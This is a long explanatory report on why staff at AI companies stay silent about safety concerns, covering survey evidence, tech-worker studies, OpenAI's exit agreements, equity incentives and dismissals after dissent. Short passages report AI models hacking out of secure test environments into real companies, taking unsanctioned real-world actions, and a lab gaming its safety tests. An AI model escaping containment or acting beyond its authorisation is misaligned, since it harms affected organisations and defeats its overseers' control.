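All five rules can apply at once in a meeting. Suppose the engineer's manager has approved the safety test and is sitting beside her when the head of product asks for concerns. If she questions the test, she criticises her manager's decision in front of other people. She also raises the problem with her manager's boss before her manager has had a chance to deal with it. She only has a suspicion, and she can't check the training data before the discussion moves on. If the head of product is annoyed, the person who decides on her promotion will have seen it.

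An email to her manager that evening avoids most of this. It doesn't embarrass anyone in public or bypass her manager, and she can spend an hour looking for evidence first. *Skip-Level Meetings*, a November 2026 paper on meetings between employees and their manager's boss, similarly notes that employees may prefer smaller, informal settings for giving honest input.

If the worker waits, the head of product may have approved the release by the time the manager reads the email. The other people in the room also never hear the doubt, though one of them might have known how to check it.

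People also learn from meetings what not to say in the next one. A man at a not-for-profit organisation told Milliken and colleagues that when he suggested new ideas in a meeting, the senior managers looked at him as if he were crazy. He then received unkind emails and became careful about speaking. Everyone else in that meeting could have drawn the same conclusion without taking any risk. Knoll and colleagues argue that a team can eventually stop discussing such things altogether. If its members all assume that nobody should embarrass the boss, they won't even talk about preparing a critical question for the chief executive's visit.

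### What people leave out of surveys

Surveys about silence may miss some of it, because people who keep things from their employer may also keep them from a survey. *The Hidden Truth Affecting Productivity*, by Visier, which sells workforce analysis software, reports that 47% of employees at least occasionally felt pressure to withhold feedback in engagement surveys, which employers use to measure how staff feel about their work. About a quarter said they did hold back honest feedback at least occasionally.

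People can also leave out a concern because a survey gives them no good place to put it. This may have happened in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, the consulting-firm study. In 20–41% of its 44 first sessions with an AI interviewer, employees raised a substantive concern about a theme they had just rated favourably.

The ratings may still have been honest. A consultant can be satisfied with her workload in general but worried about one project, and a single rating combines the two. She may also have already told her manager about the project, in which case she wasn't silent in the sense researchers use. Because every participant talked to the AI interviewer, the study can't show whether a human interviewer, or just an empty text box, would have brought out the same concerns.

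A text box probably wouldn't have brought out many concerns. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (Tamme and Levin, 2026) describes weekly team surveys at a global strategy consulting firm, which ask in two open questions what went well and what the team should do differently. In one sampled month, only about 19% of the surveys contained any written comment. Tamme and Levin propose a trial with about 2,000 consultants, comparing AI-led conversations with human coaching and surveys, and with no organised listening. They expect an AI interviewer may collect more useful information but leave people feeling less heard.

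A general rating in a survey can hide specific cases of silence. Half of the employees in the Milliken interviews said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and a company that had asked only that question would have missed most of what they went on to describe. The interviewers learned more by asking about a particular occasion, what the issue was and what the person thought would have happened if they had raised it. The Movchan question was about behaviour rather than general comfort, so this weakness is not a reason to think that 82% is too high. It is a reason to be cautious about high openness scores that an AI company reports from its own staff survey.

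### Safety concerns in logistics and other industries

TRADESAFE, a company that sells safety equipment, surveyed 503 blue-collar workers in the United States for *Why Workers Stay Silent About Safety Risks at Work*. 25% said that in the past 12 months they had seen a near-miss, an event that could easily have hurt someone, and had chosen not to report it. Among the industries reported, the share was highest in logistics and transportation, at 37%.

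Only about 70 people, 14% of the sample, worked in logistics and transportation. Even if they were a random sample, the margin of error on the 37% for logistics would be about 11 percentage points, so the survey is weak evidence that logistics is worse than manufacturing, at 33%. EHS Today's *Why are Workers Silent About Safety Risks?* opens with a more dramatic number: 54% of logistics workers had seen a colleague repeatedly break safety rules without being disciplined. That figure is about employers who don't enforce their rules, and doesn't measure how many workers kept quiet.

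The 25% is a share of all the workers, including those who saw no near-miss and so had nothing to report. If half the workers had seen one, for example, then half of those who could have reported a near-miss did not. Of the workers who felt very unsafe speaking up, 65% had left a near-miss unreported, compared with 7% of those who felt very safe. These percentages also include workers who saw no near-miss. Fear probably explains some of the gap, but badly run workplaces may also have more near-misses, which would give their workers more chances to stay silent.

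In the TRADESAFE survey, 66% of managers felt very safe speaking up, compared with 36% of frontline workers. This fits research described in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. In a laboratory experiment and two surveys, Morrison, See and Pan found that feeling powerless plays a key part in silence. A head of product who asks for concerns in a meeting may not realise how much harder it is for a junior engineer to answer than it would be for her.

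Avetta, a software company, got a far higher figure when it surveyed 516 people in construction, mining, manufacturing and other high-risk industries in October 2025. It reported that 68% regularly noticed safety risks and that 72% chose not to report them. If the 72% covers only the people who noticed risks, about half of the sample stayed silent. If it covers everyone surveyed, it must include some people who don't regularly notice risks. It is also unclear whether these people never report risks or only sometimes fail to.

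Both companies benefit when employers worry about safety, and Movchan Agency benefits from a striking headline. TRADESAFE did publish its sample's size and mix of industries and job levels, so readers can at least see how few logistics workers it included.

### Which comparisons are fair

| Who answered | What counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI workers, number unknown (Movchan Agency) | Stayed quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt risky | Apparently ever | 82% |
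| 40 employees studying management part-time (Milliken and colleagues) | Felt unable to raise an important issue with someone above them | Ever | 85% |
| Employees of one consulting firm, 44 first sessions | Rated a theme favourably, then voiced a concern about it | One session | 20–41% |
| 503 US blue-collar workers (TRADESAFE) | Saw a near-miss and did not report it | Past 12 months | 25% |
| About 70 of those workers, in logistics and transportation | The same | Past 12 months | 37% |
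| 516 US workers in high-risk industries (Avetta) | Choose not to report safety risks | Unclear | 72% |

The fairest comparison is with the Milliken interviews, because both groups consist largely of people in skilled jobs and both questions seem to cover any time in the past. AI workers seem about as likely to have stayed silent as the employees in those interviews. But each question made it easier to say yes in a different way. Milliken and colleagues accepted any important issue, including pay and harassment. The Movchan question covered fewer issues, but someone could say yes after staying quiet in a single meeting, even if she reported the concern an hour later. Because the Milliken interviews involved so few people, the true figure for similar employees could easily be ten points higher or lower than 85%.

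Comparing 82% with TRADESAFE's 25% or 37% would be unfair, mainly because the TRADESAFE figures cover one year. If 25% of workers left a near-miss unreported each year, and each year were independent of the others, the share who had done so at least once after n years would be 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which reaches 82% after about six years. At the logistics rate of 37%, it would take less than four. In reality the same people probably stay silent year after year, so the total would grow more slowly, but a modest yearly rate can still lead to a high lifetime rate.

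The consulting-firm figure is not a rate of silence, so it can't show whether consultants are quieter than AI workers. It is hard to conclude anything from Avetta's 72% being close to 82%, because we don't know who the 72% covers or how often they stay silent.

In three studies of other workplaces, people gave futility as a reason for silence at least as often as fear of punishment. In the TRADESAFE survey, 36% cited a belief that nothing would change, and 20% cited fear of retaliation from management. Avetta found 36% and 29% for similar answers, and the Milliken interviews found 25% and 22.5%. The three groups are very different, and the gap in the Milliken interviews is a single person. If AI workers have similar reasons, the Movchan figure may leave out many silent people.

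People are sometimes wrong to believe that speaking up is futile. Tamme and Levin cite a study of 555 occasions over four years on which employees raised an issue through a formal system for tracking improvements. On average, the organisation acted on 71.1% of them, and on 83.1% of the urgent ones. A company with a similar record could encourage people to speak up just by telling them about it. But employees may have submitted only the issues they expected the organisation to act on, and a system for improving everyday work is very different from a meeting in which one engineer's doubt could delay a product launch.

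Other technology workers would be a closer match for AI workers than any of these groups, because they build similar products and often receive part of their pay in shares.

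## How technology workers raise ethical and safety concerns

In studies of technology workers, people often raised concerns, but the product went ahead anyway. Colleagues agreed but had no time, a manager decided the concern was outside the project, or nobody who heard it had the power to act on it.

For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on. They recruited people through Twitter, programming message boards, the blog of the programmers' question site Stack Overflow, and a developer meetup. They collected 115 written answers between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. They asked separately what people did and what made it harder to act, which Movchan Agency apparently did not, judging by how Mousicos reports its question.

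The study relied on volunteers, so it can't show how common such concerns are. A survey by researchers in Oslo gives a rough idea. IT Brew (2026) reported that more than half of the 421 developers surveyed had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. But they may have come to regret it long after the work was finished, so the survey doesn't show that they had a concern they could have raised at the time.

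Of the 115 respondents, 17 wrote about military uses of their work, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. Few had a concern like that of the engineer in the release meeting, who doubts a safety test. Only one of the 21 interviewees worked for a Big Tech company at the time, though most were building "smart" machines.

### Small concerns and large ones

Widder and colleagues sorted the concerns by how much of the organisation's plans they called into question. The smallest were about a bug, and progressively larger ones were about a feature, a whole product, and the organisation's reason for existing. Larger concerns were harder to resolve.

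One software consultant raised both a small concern and a larger one. After several well-publicised crane accidents, he reported a possible error in software that simulated construction cranes. The company investigated thoroughly and found that someone had entered data wrongly. On another project, he objected to a feature that rounded the GPS coordinates of properties, because it would wrongly deny some people insurance. He suggested adding a third answer, "maybe", for properties close to a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

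The same man was involved in both cases, so courage alone doesn't explain the different results. In the first case he was helping people get what they already wanted, while in the second he was questioning something the client had asked for.

In an extreme case, an employee of a payday lender thought, perhaps correctly, that it was pointless to object to the business model because he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

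The engineer can present her doubt as a bug ("Some test questions may have been in the training data"), an objection to a product ("We shouldn't release this model until we have a better test"), or an objection to the company's reason for existing ("We shouldn't be building models this capable"). Much of what the 72% in the Movchan survey who support a pause might want to say would also be an objection to the company's reason for existing.

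### What people did and what stopped them

The table shows some of the things that people in the study tried.

| What the worker did | The concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed a technical fix | A work app would track employees on their own phones | The manager agreed about privacy but said the fix was too much work |
| Argued from the company's interests | Software that identifies faces could help surveillance | The team switched to checking whether two photos show the same person |
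| Refused to do the task | A rushed update to hospital software could endanger patients | Management reconsidered whether the update was necessary |
| Turned down the contract | Not stated | The company hired someone else |

The researcher who worried about face identification told his managers that the team had too few people to build it. He got a better product without having to win the ethical argument. But a manager who later hires more people has no reason left not to build the original system.

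One respondent, asked what had made it harder to act, wrote only "Money." Others mentioned families to support. One interviewee found it easier to act because he had received life insurance money after his father died. Another described Indian engineers in the United States on H-1B visas, who have to find another job quickly or leave the country if they lose theirs.

Nobody quoted in the paper mentions unvested shares. This is only weak evidence against the Movchan result on equity, because many interviewees were contractors or worked outside the technology industry. Fear of blacklisting does appear. After an interviewee in humanitarian aid raised an ethical concern, a director told him that the sector was small and his career in it was pretty much over.

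Respondents said hostile managers made it harder to speak up, but some said friendly ones did too. One person found it harder to object because the boss was "a friendly chap". Another said working remotely had helped, because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion. This complicates the usual advice that managers should build warm relationships with their teams.

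Speaking up could also be miserable. The consultant who objected to the insurance feature described his confrontation with the client as one of the most terrifying moments of his life. Another interviewee spent weeks in bed with depression after a failed attempt to raise a concern.

### Whether a team can criticise its own product

*Power and Play*, a companion study by Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024), looked at what gives team members a "license to critique", or room to raise concerns that the company's ethics guidelines don't list. The 16 participants came from three teams at two multinational companies and, for comparison, a group of activists.

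Each group played a card game called *What Could Go Wrong?* for 90 minutes. Players match a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user or locusts, and discuss what harm might follow. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players about how the game compared with discussions at work.

During one game, a card that read "Random Crashes" prompted a man to tell his teammates that a robot he had once worked on had killed its operator. His team was developing AI hardware for factories and needed to hear about it, but he had never told them, even though they often discussed safety. He may have kept quiet because the memory was painful rather than because sharing it felt risky.

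Participants described ordinary meetings as less open. One woman found it hard to criticise a new technology in a large meeting while colleagues filled the chat with praise and thumbs-up emojis. Another had heard that she was too negative, and now voiced disagreement only about the things she felt most strongly about. A third would discuss the surveillance software on company laptops with her peers, but not when managers were in the room.

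Teams also limited criticism by deciding what was in "scope". Calling a concern out of scope does not dispute it, so the person who raised it has nothing to argue against. One participant said that when a colleague brought up the climate impact of large language models in a big team meeting, nobody wanted to hear it because management had told them to use the models.

In one encouraging exception, members of a team that played with their manager present said they didn't censor themselves. But that team's job was to evaluate the ethics of products, so its members had more permission than most to speak openly.

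Widder and colleagues doubt that games like this change products. Players spoke freely because what they said had no consequences, and one participant had seen people in ethics training become defensive as soon as the discussion turned to their own projects. Staff at an AI company who talk openly in a workshop may therefore not do so in a release meeting.

### People whose job is to raise concerns

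Some companies employ specialists in AI ethics, who might find it easier to object than other workers. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom were doing or had done this work at technology companies. The researchers contacted more than 150 people. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the study may have missed the people with the most to fear.

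The specialists said that engineers and product managers were mostly pleasant and willing to help. But the specialists generally lacked the authority to order a change before a launch, so they had to persuade product managers, who controlled the time and money. One former employee of a large company recalled pressure to launch but no hostility to her suggestions.

Product teams often consulted the specialists after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when changes were hardest to make. Companies also reorganised their teams so often that specialists lost the contacts they relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues asked product managers at large technology firms about this work, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is tiny and came from the researchers' own networks, but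 the result is a bad sign for teams that depend on persuading product managers.

A specialist whom the paper calls Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He realised that if a serious problem appeared close to a launch, he would be the one to find it and would have to blow the whistle without protection. Making it one person's job to object had concentrated the risk on him without making it safe to object.

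### What staff at leading AI companies said in 2024

These studies mostly cover fairness, privacy and harmful uses. The March 2024 report on worries among staff at leading AI companies is closer to the subject of the Movchan headline because it includes fears of catastrophe. Gladstone AI wrote it for the US State Department after speaking with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

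Perrigo described several of the concerns. One person said their lab had a lax approach to safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another thought their lab couldn't contain a highly capable system that tried to escape. An expert with direct knowledge of one lab believed it was gaming its safety tests. A developer that knows the test questions in advance can deliberately adjust a model to pass them, whereas the engineer suspects something similar happened by accident.

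Many of these people expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public, according to Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive. Someone can worry about this without fearing punishment. The same worry may also keep an employee quiet in a meeting if she thinks she can raise only a few objections and wants to save them for something worse, though she then risks never raising them.

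Anonymity probably made these people more willing to talk, but it also makes their claims hard to check. Readers can't tell which company each complaint is about, or whether two complaints are about the same one, and a company can't answer an accusation that doesn't name it. Gladstone also chose which excerpts to share, and it was urging the government to act. The excerpts don't show how many insiders had these worries.

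By September 2026, Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and issued a public warning under his own name (Fortune, 2026). He pointed to models from several developers that had hacked out of secure test environments and into real companies. Outsiders can check a claim like that, and Fortune reported that models in internal tests at both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world. But Marks spoke as he was leaving, so his warning is weak evidence of how free his former colleagues feel to speak.

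### What had changed by 2026

Companies now have more formal ways to deal with ethical concerns. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. In the early studies, a developer might discover a bias by chance and mention it in casual conversation. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialised jobs, regular fairness tests and review boards. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. A change in participants can't explain that result.

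Priorities have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development, and many describe leaders pushing back when it would cost money or delay a launch. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, but their employer would not obviously want a finding that reflects badly on the industry.

*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes emotional and moral fatigue among practitioners who keep raising fairness concerns at companies focused on speed and performance.

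*Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in AI development roles in 43 countries about their ethical perceptions, practices and knowledge. It did not measure how willing staff at frontier developers are to speak up, and a worker can know the company's principles and still say nothing in a meeting. Formal channels for raising concerns have multiplied, and OpenAI (2026) has published its policy for employees who do so, but a policy doesn't show how many people use it or how willing they are to speak up.

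### From first doubt to release decision

Suppose the engineer stays silent in the release meeting and instead raises her doubt through the usual channels a few weeks before launch. The process could fail at any of six steps.

1. She decides whether to mention it, and may drop it. One woman without an engineering background told the *Power and Play* researchers that when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether she was the one who was wrong. The engineer might also assume that the safety specialists have already checked.
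2. She tells her manager, and softens it. "This score may be meaningless" becomes "we might want to refresh the questions at some point."
3. Her manager takes it to the product team and reclassifies it as a matter of quality. A specialist in the study by Ali and colleagues did this on purpose. She rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and offered to help them make a better product. This can win a hearing, but the doubt about safety now competes with complaints about slow response times.
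4. The product team asks for proof, and may drop the concern without it. An intern at a large technology company had to look for evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost more than restricting it, and never saw any that was strong enough. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that common AI ethics practices give numbers more authority than people's experience. The engineer can't get a number until someone reruns the test, and the team may not pay for a rerun until she has one.
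5. The team agrees to a new test but has no time for a full one. It runs a short version and promises the rest after the launch, which softens the concern again.
6. The head of product reads a summary. It gives the 98% refusal rate and adds that the team plans to update the test questions next quarter. She approves the release.

Nobody in this sequence threatens the engineer or lies, and each person could truthfully say they had passed the concern on or dealt with it.

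Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the six steps preserves 80% of concerns, independently of the others. About 26% would get through all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If the company made everyone psychologically safe enough to talk to their manager, so that nothing was lost at the second step, the share would rise to about 33%, and most concerns would still be lost.

A company can also remove steps from the process of raising a concern. Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required an assessment at the start of development and sent sensitive products to a committee for approval. A committee that can refuse approval doesn't have to persuade a product manager. An early assessment wouldn't catch a flaw in a test the team runs later, so the company would need a similar check before release.

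The engineer can also skip the intermediate steps by speaking in the release meeting, where the person who can delay the launch will hear her doubt in her own words. Emailing her manager that evening may be safer for her, but her concern would then have to go through all of those steps.

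## OpenAI's exit agreements and the fear of losing equity

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. This is the clearest known case of an AI company tying equity to what people say, so it is relevant to the Movchan survey, in which 40% of the silent workers reported a fear of losing equity. But the survey was about silence in meetings, and the agreements applied to people who were leaving.

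### What departing staff had to sign

Willison (2024) quotes the first Vox report, from 17 May, which found that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

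A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a company. It goes further than a confidentiality agreement, which only protects secrets. A former employee bound only by confidentiality could call a company reckless based on a newspaper article, but a non-disparagement clause would forbid that.

Companies that want such a promise usually offer severance pay in return. OpenAI offered only the vested shares, which employees tend to see as pay they have already received. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

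Vox published internal documents in a second story on 22 May. One letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose their vested equity. In two cases, the exit papers expired after only seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, and OpenAI repeated the seven-day deadline. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". When a third person refused to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI stopped talking about cancelling his shares and instead told him he could not take part in future share sales.

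Most of the former employees gave in, according to Vox. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, did not. He wrote online that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still not completely free to speak, because he had accepted confidentiality terms when he joined.

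### How OpenAI responded

The day after the first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox found Kwon's signature on a separation letter containing the threat, and Altman's on documents from April 2023 that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave it broad power over former employees' shares. A signature doesn't prove that someone read every clause, but OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether the documents contradicted Altman's account. In April 2025, former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that the brief included a declaration by Todor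 Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for a competitor, Anthropic. Markov accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew.

OpenAI quickly changed the terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May the company told former employees it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. On those terms, Kokotajlo could keep his shares. OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it. It did not release people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

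Vox noted that OpenAI had not ruled out excluding people from share sales for refusing to sign or for criticising the company. A spokesperson said only that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change.

Outsiders couldn't easily check whether OpenAI had released everyone from the secret agreements, because anyone left out would have broken their agreement by saying so. But the court brief shows that by 2025 at least some former employees felt able to criticise the company in public.

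### The complaint to the SEC

The dispute then moved to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, wrote that his law firm had filed a complaint for one or more current or former employees, then sent a letter to the agency's chair on 1 July. Current and former AI workers had published the "Right to Warn" open letter a few weeks earlier.

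The complaint covered more than exit agreements. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reports that the letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements barred employees from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them waive any right to a whistleblower award. The SEC can pay these awards to people whose information leads to a successful case. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding reports to the agency. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reports that the whistleblowers asked for a fine for every improper agreement.

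OpenAI was already revising its terms, but the letter argued that the SEC should still act. It cited the SEC's first case of this kind, in 2015, when the agency sanctioned the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to fix the wording.

ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* described the complaint as being about workers' freedom to speak about the risks of AI. The SEC rule is narrower and would cover the engineer's doubt about a safety test only if it also pointed to a possible securities violation, for example if the company had used the test score to mislead investors.

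No SEC finding or penalty over the agreements has become public. That doesn't mean the SEC cleared OpenAI, because the agency can investigate privately and close a case without announcing it. On 1 August 2024, US Senator Grassley wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements and for details of any SEC investigations of the company since 2023 (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. The background note in a 2025 press release from his office mentions the letter but not a reply.

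### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. An employee may know how the company trains its models, which security flaws it hasn't fixed, or what wording gets a model to give dangerous help. Publishing that wording could cause the harm that safety staff are trying to prevent.

People also move between competitors. Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching xAI employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reported that a judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She wrote that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. The case is better evidence that companies worry about leaks than that departing employees cause them.

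Confidentiality can make it easier to speak up in meetings. An engineer may be more willing to call a colleague's test unreliable if she trusts that nobody in the room will post her words online.

These reasons don't justify a lifelong ban on criticism. A separate argument for non-disparagement clauses is that after a bitter dismissal, both sides may prefer a payment and a promise to leave each other alone. Such a deal is easier to defend if the company pays something new and the person may tell others that they signed. Then a journalist who gets a bland answer from a former employee at least knows how to interpret it.

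### What affects someone in a meeting

The exit terms did not prohibit current employees from objecting in meetings, so the engineer could have told the head of product that the safety test was worthless. Equity can still discourage her from speaking up, and most of the ways it does this don't require an unusual contract.

| Term | When it applies | What it means for the engineer in the release meeting |
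|---|---|---|
| Gradual vesting | While she works there | If the company dismisses her, she normally loses her unvested shares |
| Company's power to cancel a dismissed employee's vested shares | On dismissal | She could also lose shares she has already earned |
| Company's control over share sales | While the company is private | She may need its goodwill to turn her shares into money |
| Confidentiality agreement | From when she joins | She can object internally but can't publish the test results |
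| Non-disparagement clause | After she leaves, if she signs | No direct effect |

According to Vox, OpenAI's 2023 documents allowed it, at its sole discretion, to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. This clause matters more to what employees say in meetings than the non-disparagement clause in its exit agreements, because a current employee could lose equity by upsetting someone with the power to dismiss them. However, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and only employees who knew about the clause could have feared it.

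The third row matters because staff at a private company usually have to wait to sell their shares until the company arranges a sale, called a tender offer, and these can be years apart. A company that decides who may take part can leave someone with shares worth millions on paper and no way to sell them, while still saying truthfully that it has never taken back anyone's shares.

Exit terms may also affect meetings indirectly. The economist Hirschman argued that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining can leave. An engineer who can resign and say why in public has a stronger position than one who would have to resign quietly. Colleagues also learn less from a quiet resignation. If the person who ran the safety tests left last year and has said nothing since, they can't tell whether he had no concerns or signed an agreement not to voice them.

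### What an objection might cost

Ordinary vesting is probably enough to explain much of the fear. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an employee has $1 million in unvested shares and thinks she has a 2% chance of losing her job if she raises an objection. Her expected loss is 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000, which is a lot for one comment in a meeting.

| Chance of losing the job | $200,000 unvested | $1 million unvested | $5 million unvested |
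|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| 2% | $4,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% | $20,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

An employee with $5 million in unvested equity and a 0.5% chance of dismissal has an expected loss of $25,000, compared with $20,000 for an employee with $200,000 and a 10% chance. So senior staff with enough equity on paper could be very cautious even at a company that almost never punishes dissent. A manager who wants them to speak up would have to convince them that the risk is close to zero, which is much harder than convincing them that it is small.

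The risk also grows with each objection. If the employee raises ten objections in a year, and each has an independent 2% chance of getting her fired, her chance of losing the job is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With $1 million still unvested, her expected loss would be about $183,000. She might reasonably decide to raise only two or three of her ten concerns, and she may not choose the right ones.

The calculation leaves out the employee's salary and any damage to her reputation, which would make the loss larger. It also treats a 2% chance of losing $1 million as no worse than a certain loss of $20,000, but most people would find the 2% chance worse if the shares were most of their wealth. Economists often model this by assuming that equal percentage changes in wealth matter equally. Under that assumption, if her total wealth is $1.25 million, including the unvested shares, she would give up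 about $40,000 to avoid the risk, twice the expected loss.

Other omissions may make speaking up look riskier than it is. A new employer may offer her shares. If they were worth $600,000, her net loss on dismissal would be $400,000, and the expected loss would fall to $8,000. She might also lose her job for keeping quiet, if the model later causes harm and the company finds out she had doubts.

Equity can also be a reason to speak. Suppose she has another $1 million in vested shares and believes her objection would make a scandal that halves the share price one percentage point less likely. Speaking up would protect an expected 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000 of her own wealth. That is a quarter of what she risks by objecting, and the other shareholders get most of the benefit without sharing the risk. She may also hope that a colleague with fewer shares will speak first.

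### What changes when a company goes public

Rising valuations have made unvested shares more valuable. Gülen (2026), in *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*, reported that Anthropic offered in February 2026 to buy shares from staff in a sale that could reach $5–6 billion. The sale valued the company at $350 billion, up from $183 billion the previous September. Ignoring the effect of newly issued shares, an unvested grant worth $1 million in September would have been worth about $1.9 million at the February sale price, and a 2% chance of losing it would have meant an expected loss of $38,000. The sale also gave some staff cash they could keep if they lost their jobs, and it was apparently open to former employees.

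Anthropic went public in November 2026. At the offer price of $83 a share, its 13.4 billion shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. According to *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a MarketWatch article, directors and officers other than the founders, together with current and former staff and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Restrictions on further blocks end on set dates, starting with up to 303 million shares on 15 December. A published timetable gives a company much less room to reward or punish individual shareholders than a tender offer does.

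Employees can still fear losing unvested shares after a company goes public, when the shares have a daily price. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $88.30 by the close on 20 November. For an employee with 9,000 unvested shares, the expected loss from a 2% risk of dismissal would have fallen from about $20,000 to about $16,000. By June 2026, OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, had filed confidentially to go public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Until its shares start trading, its staff depend on sales that the company arranges.

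A large payout doesn't keep everyone quiet. About ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, one of its researchers, apparently Marks, quit with a public warning. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a colleague then put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. If that colleague held unvested shares, they would soon be much easier to value and eventually to sell. But Anthropic's leaders also talk publicly about catastrophic risks, so a general warning may be safer there than saying in a release meeting that a particular launch should wait.

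## Dismissals after dissent and the fear of being blacklisted

In the Movchan survey, 42% of the workers who explained their silence said they feared blacklisting. This fear is about losing a job after speaking up and then being refused work by other employers in the field. Several AI workers have lost jobs soon after raising concerns, though their employers dispute the reason. There is much less evidence that other employers in the industry then refused to hire them.

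### Timnit Gebru and Google, 2020

Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models (MIT Technology Review, 2020). That November, her manager's manager told her to retract it within about a week.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints emails from both sides. Gebru wrote that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for feedback. Her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she wasn't allowed to know who had written them. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, told staff that reviewers had received the paper a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks. He also said the paper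 ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

Gebru and Google disagree on whether she resigned. Data Center Dynamics describes an unpublished email in which Gebru, by her own account, refused to retract the paper without further discussion and said she would resign after an appropriate time if that discussion didn't happen. Google replied that it couldn't meet her conditions, accepted her resignation immediately and cut off her accounts. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her over a different email, in which she told an internal group for women and their allies to stop writing diversity documents because nothing came of them. According to VentureBeat, she said Google called that email "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

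The unpublished email might show whether she offered to resign, but not why Google wanted the paper withdrawn. Both sides agree that she left after that request (Fortune, 2020), so the paper started the dispute even by Google's account. It is less clear whether Google would have been as strict about a late paper on a harmless subject.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI, 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information. Aschenbrenner worked on the "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems far smarter than people.

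Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the account he gave on a podcast two months later. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. Colleagues and some of the leadership mostly told him it was helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. He said the leadership was very unhappy about this and human resources gave him a formal warning.

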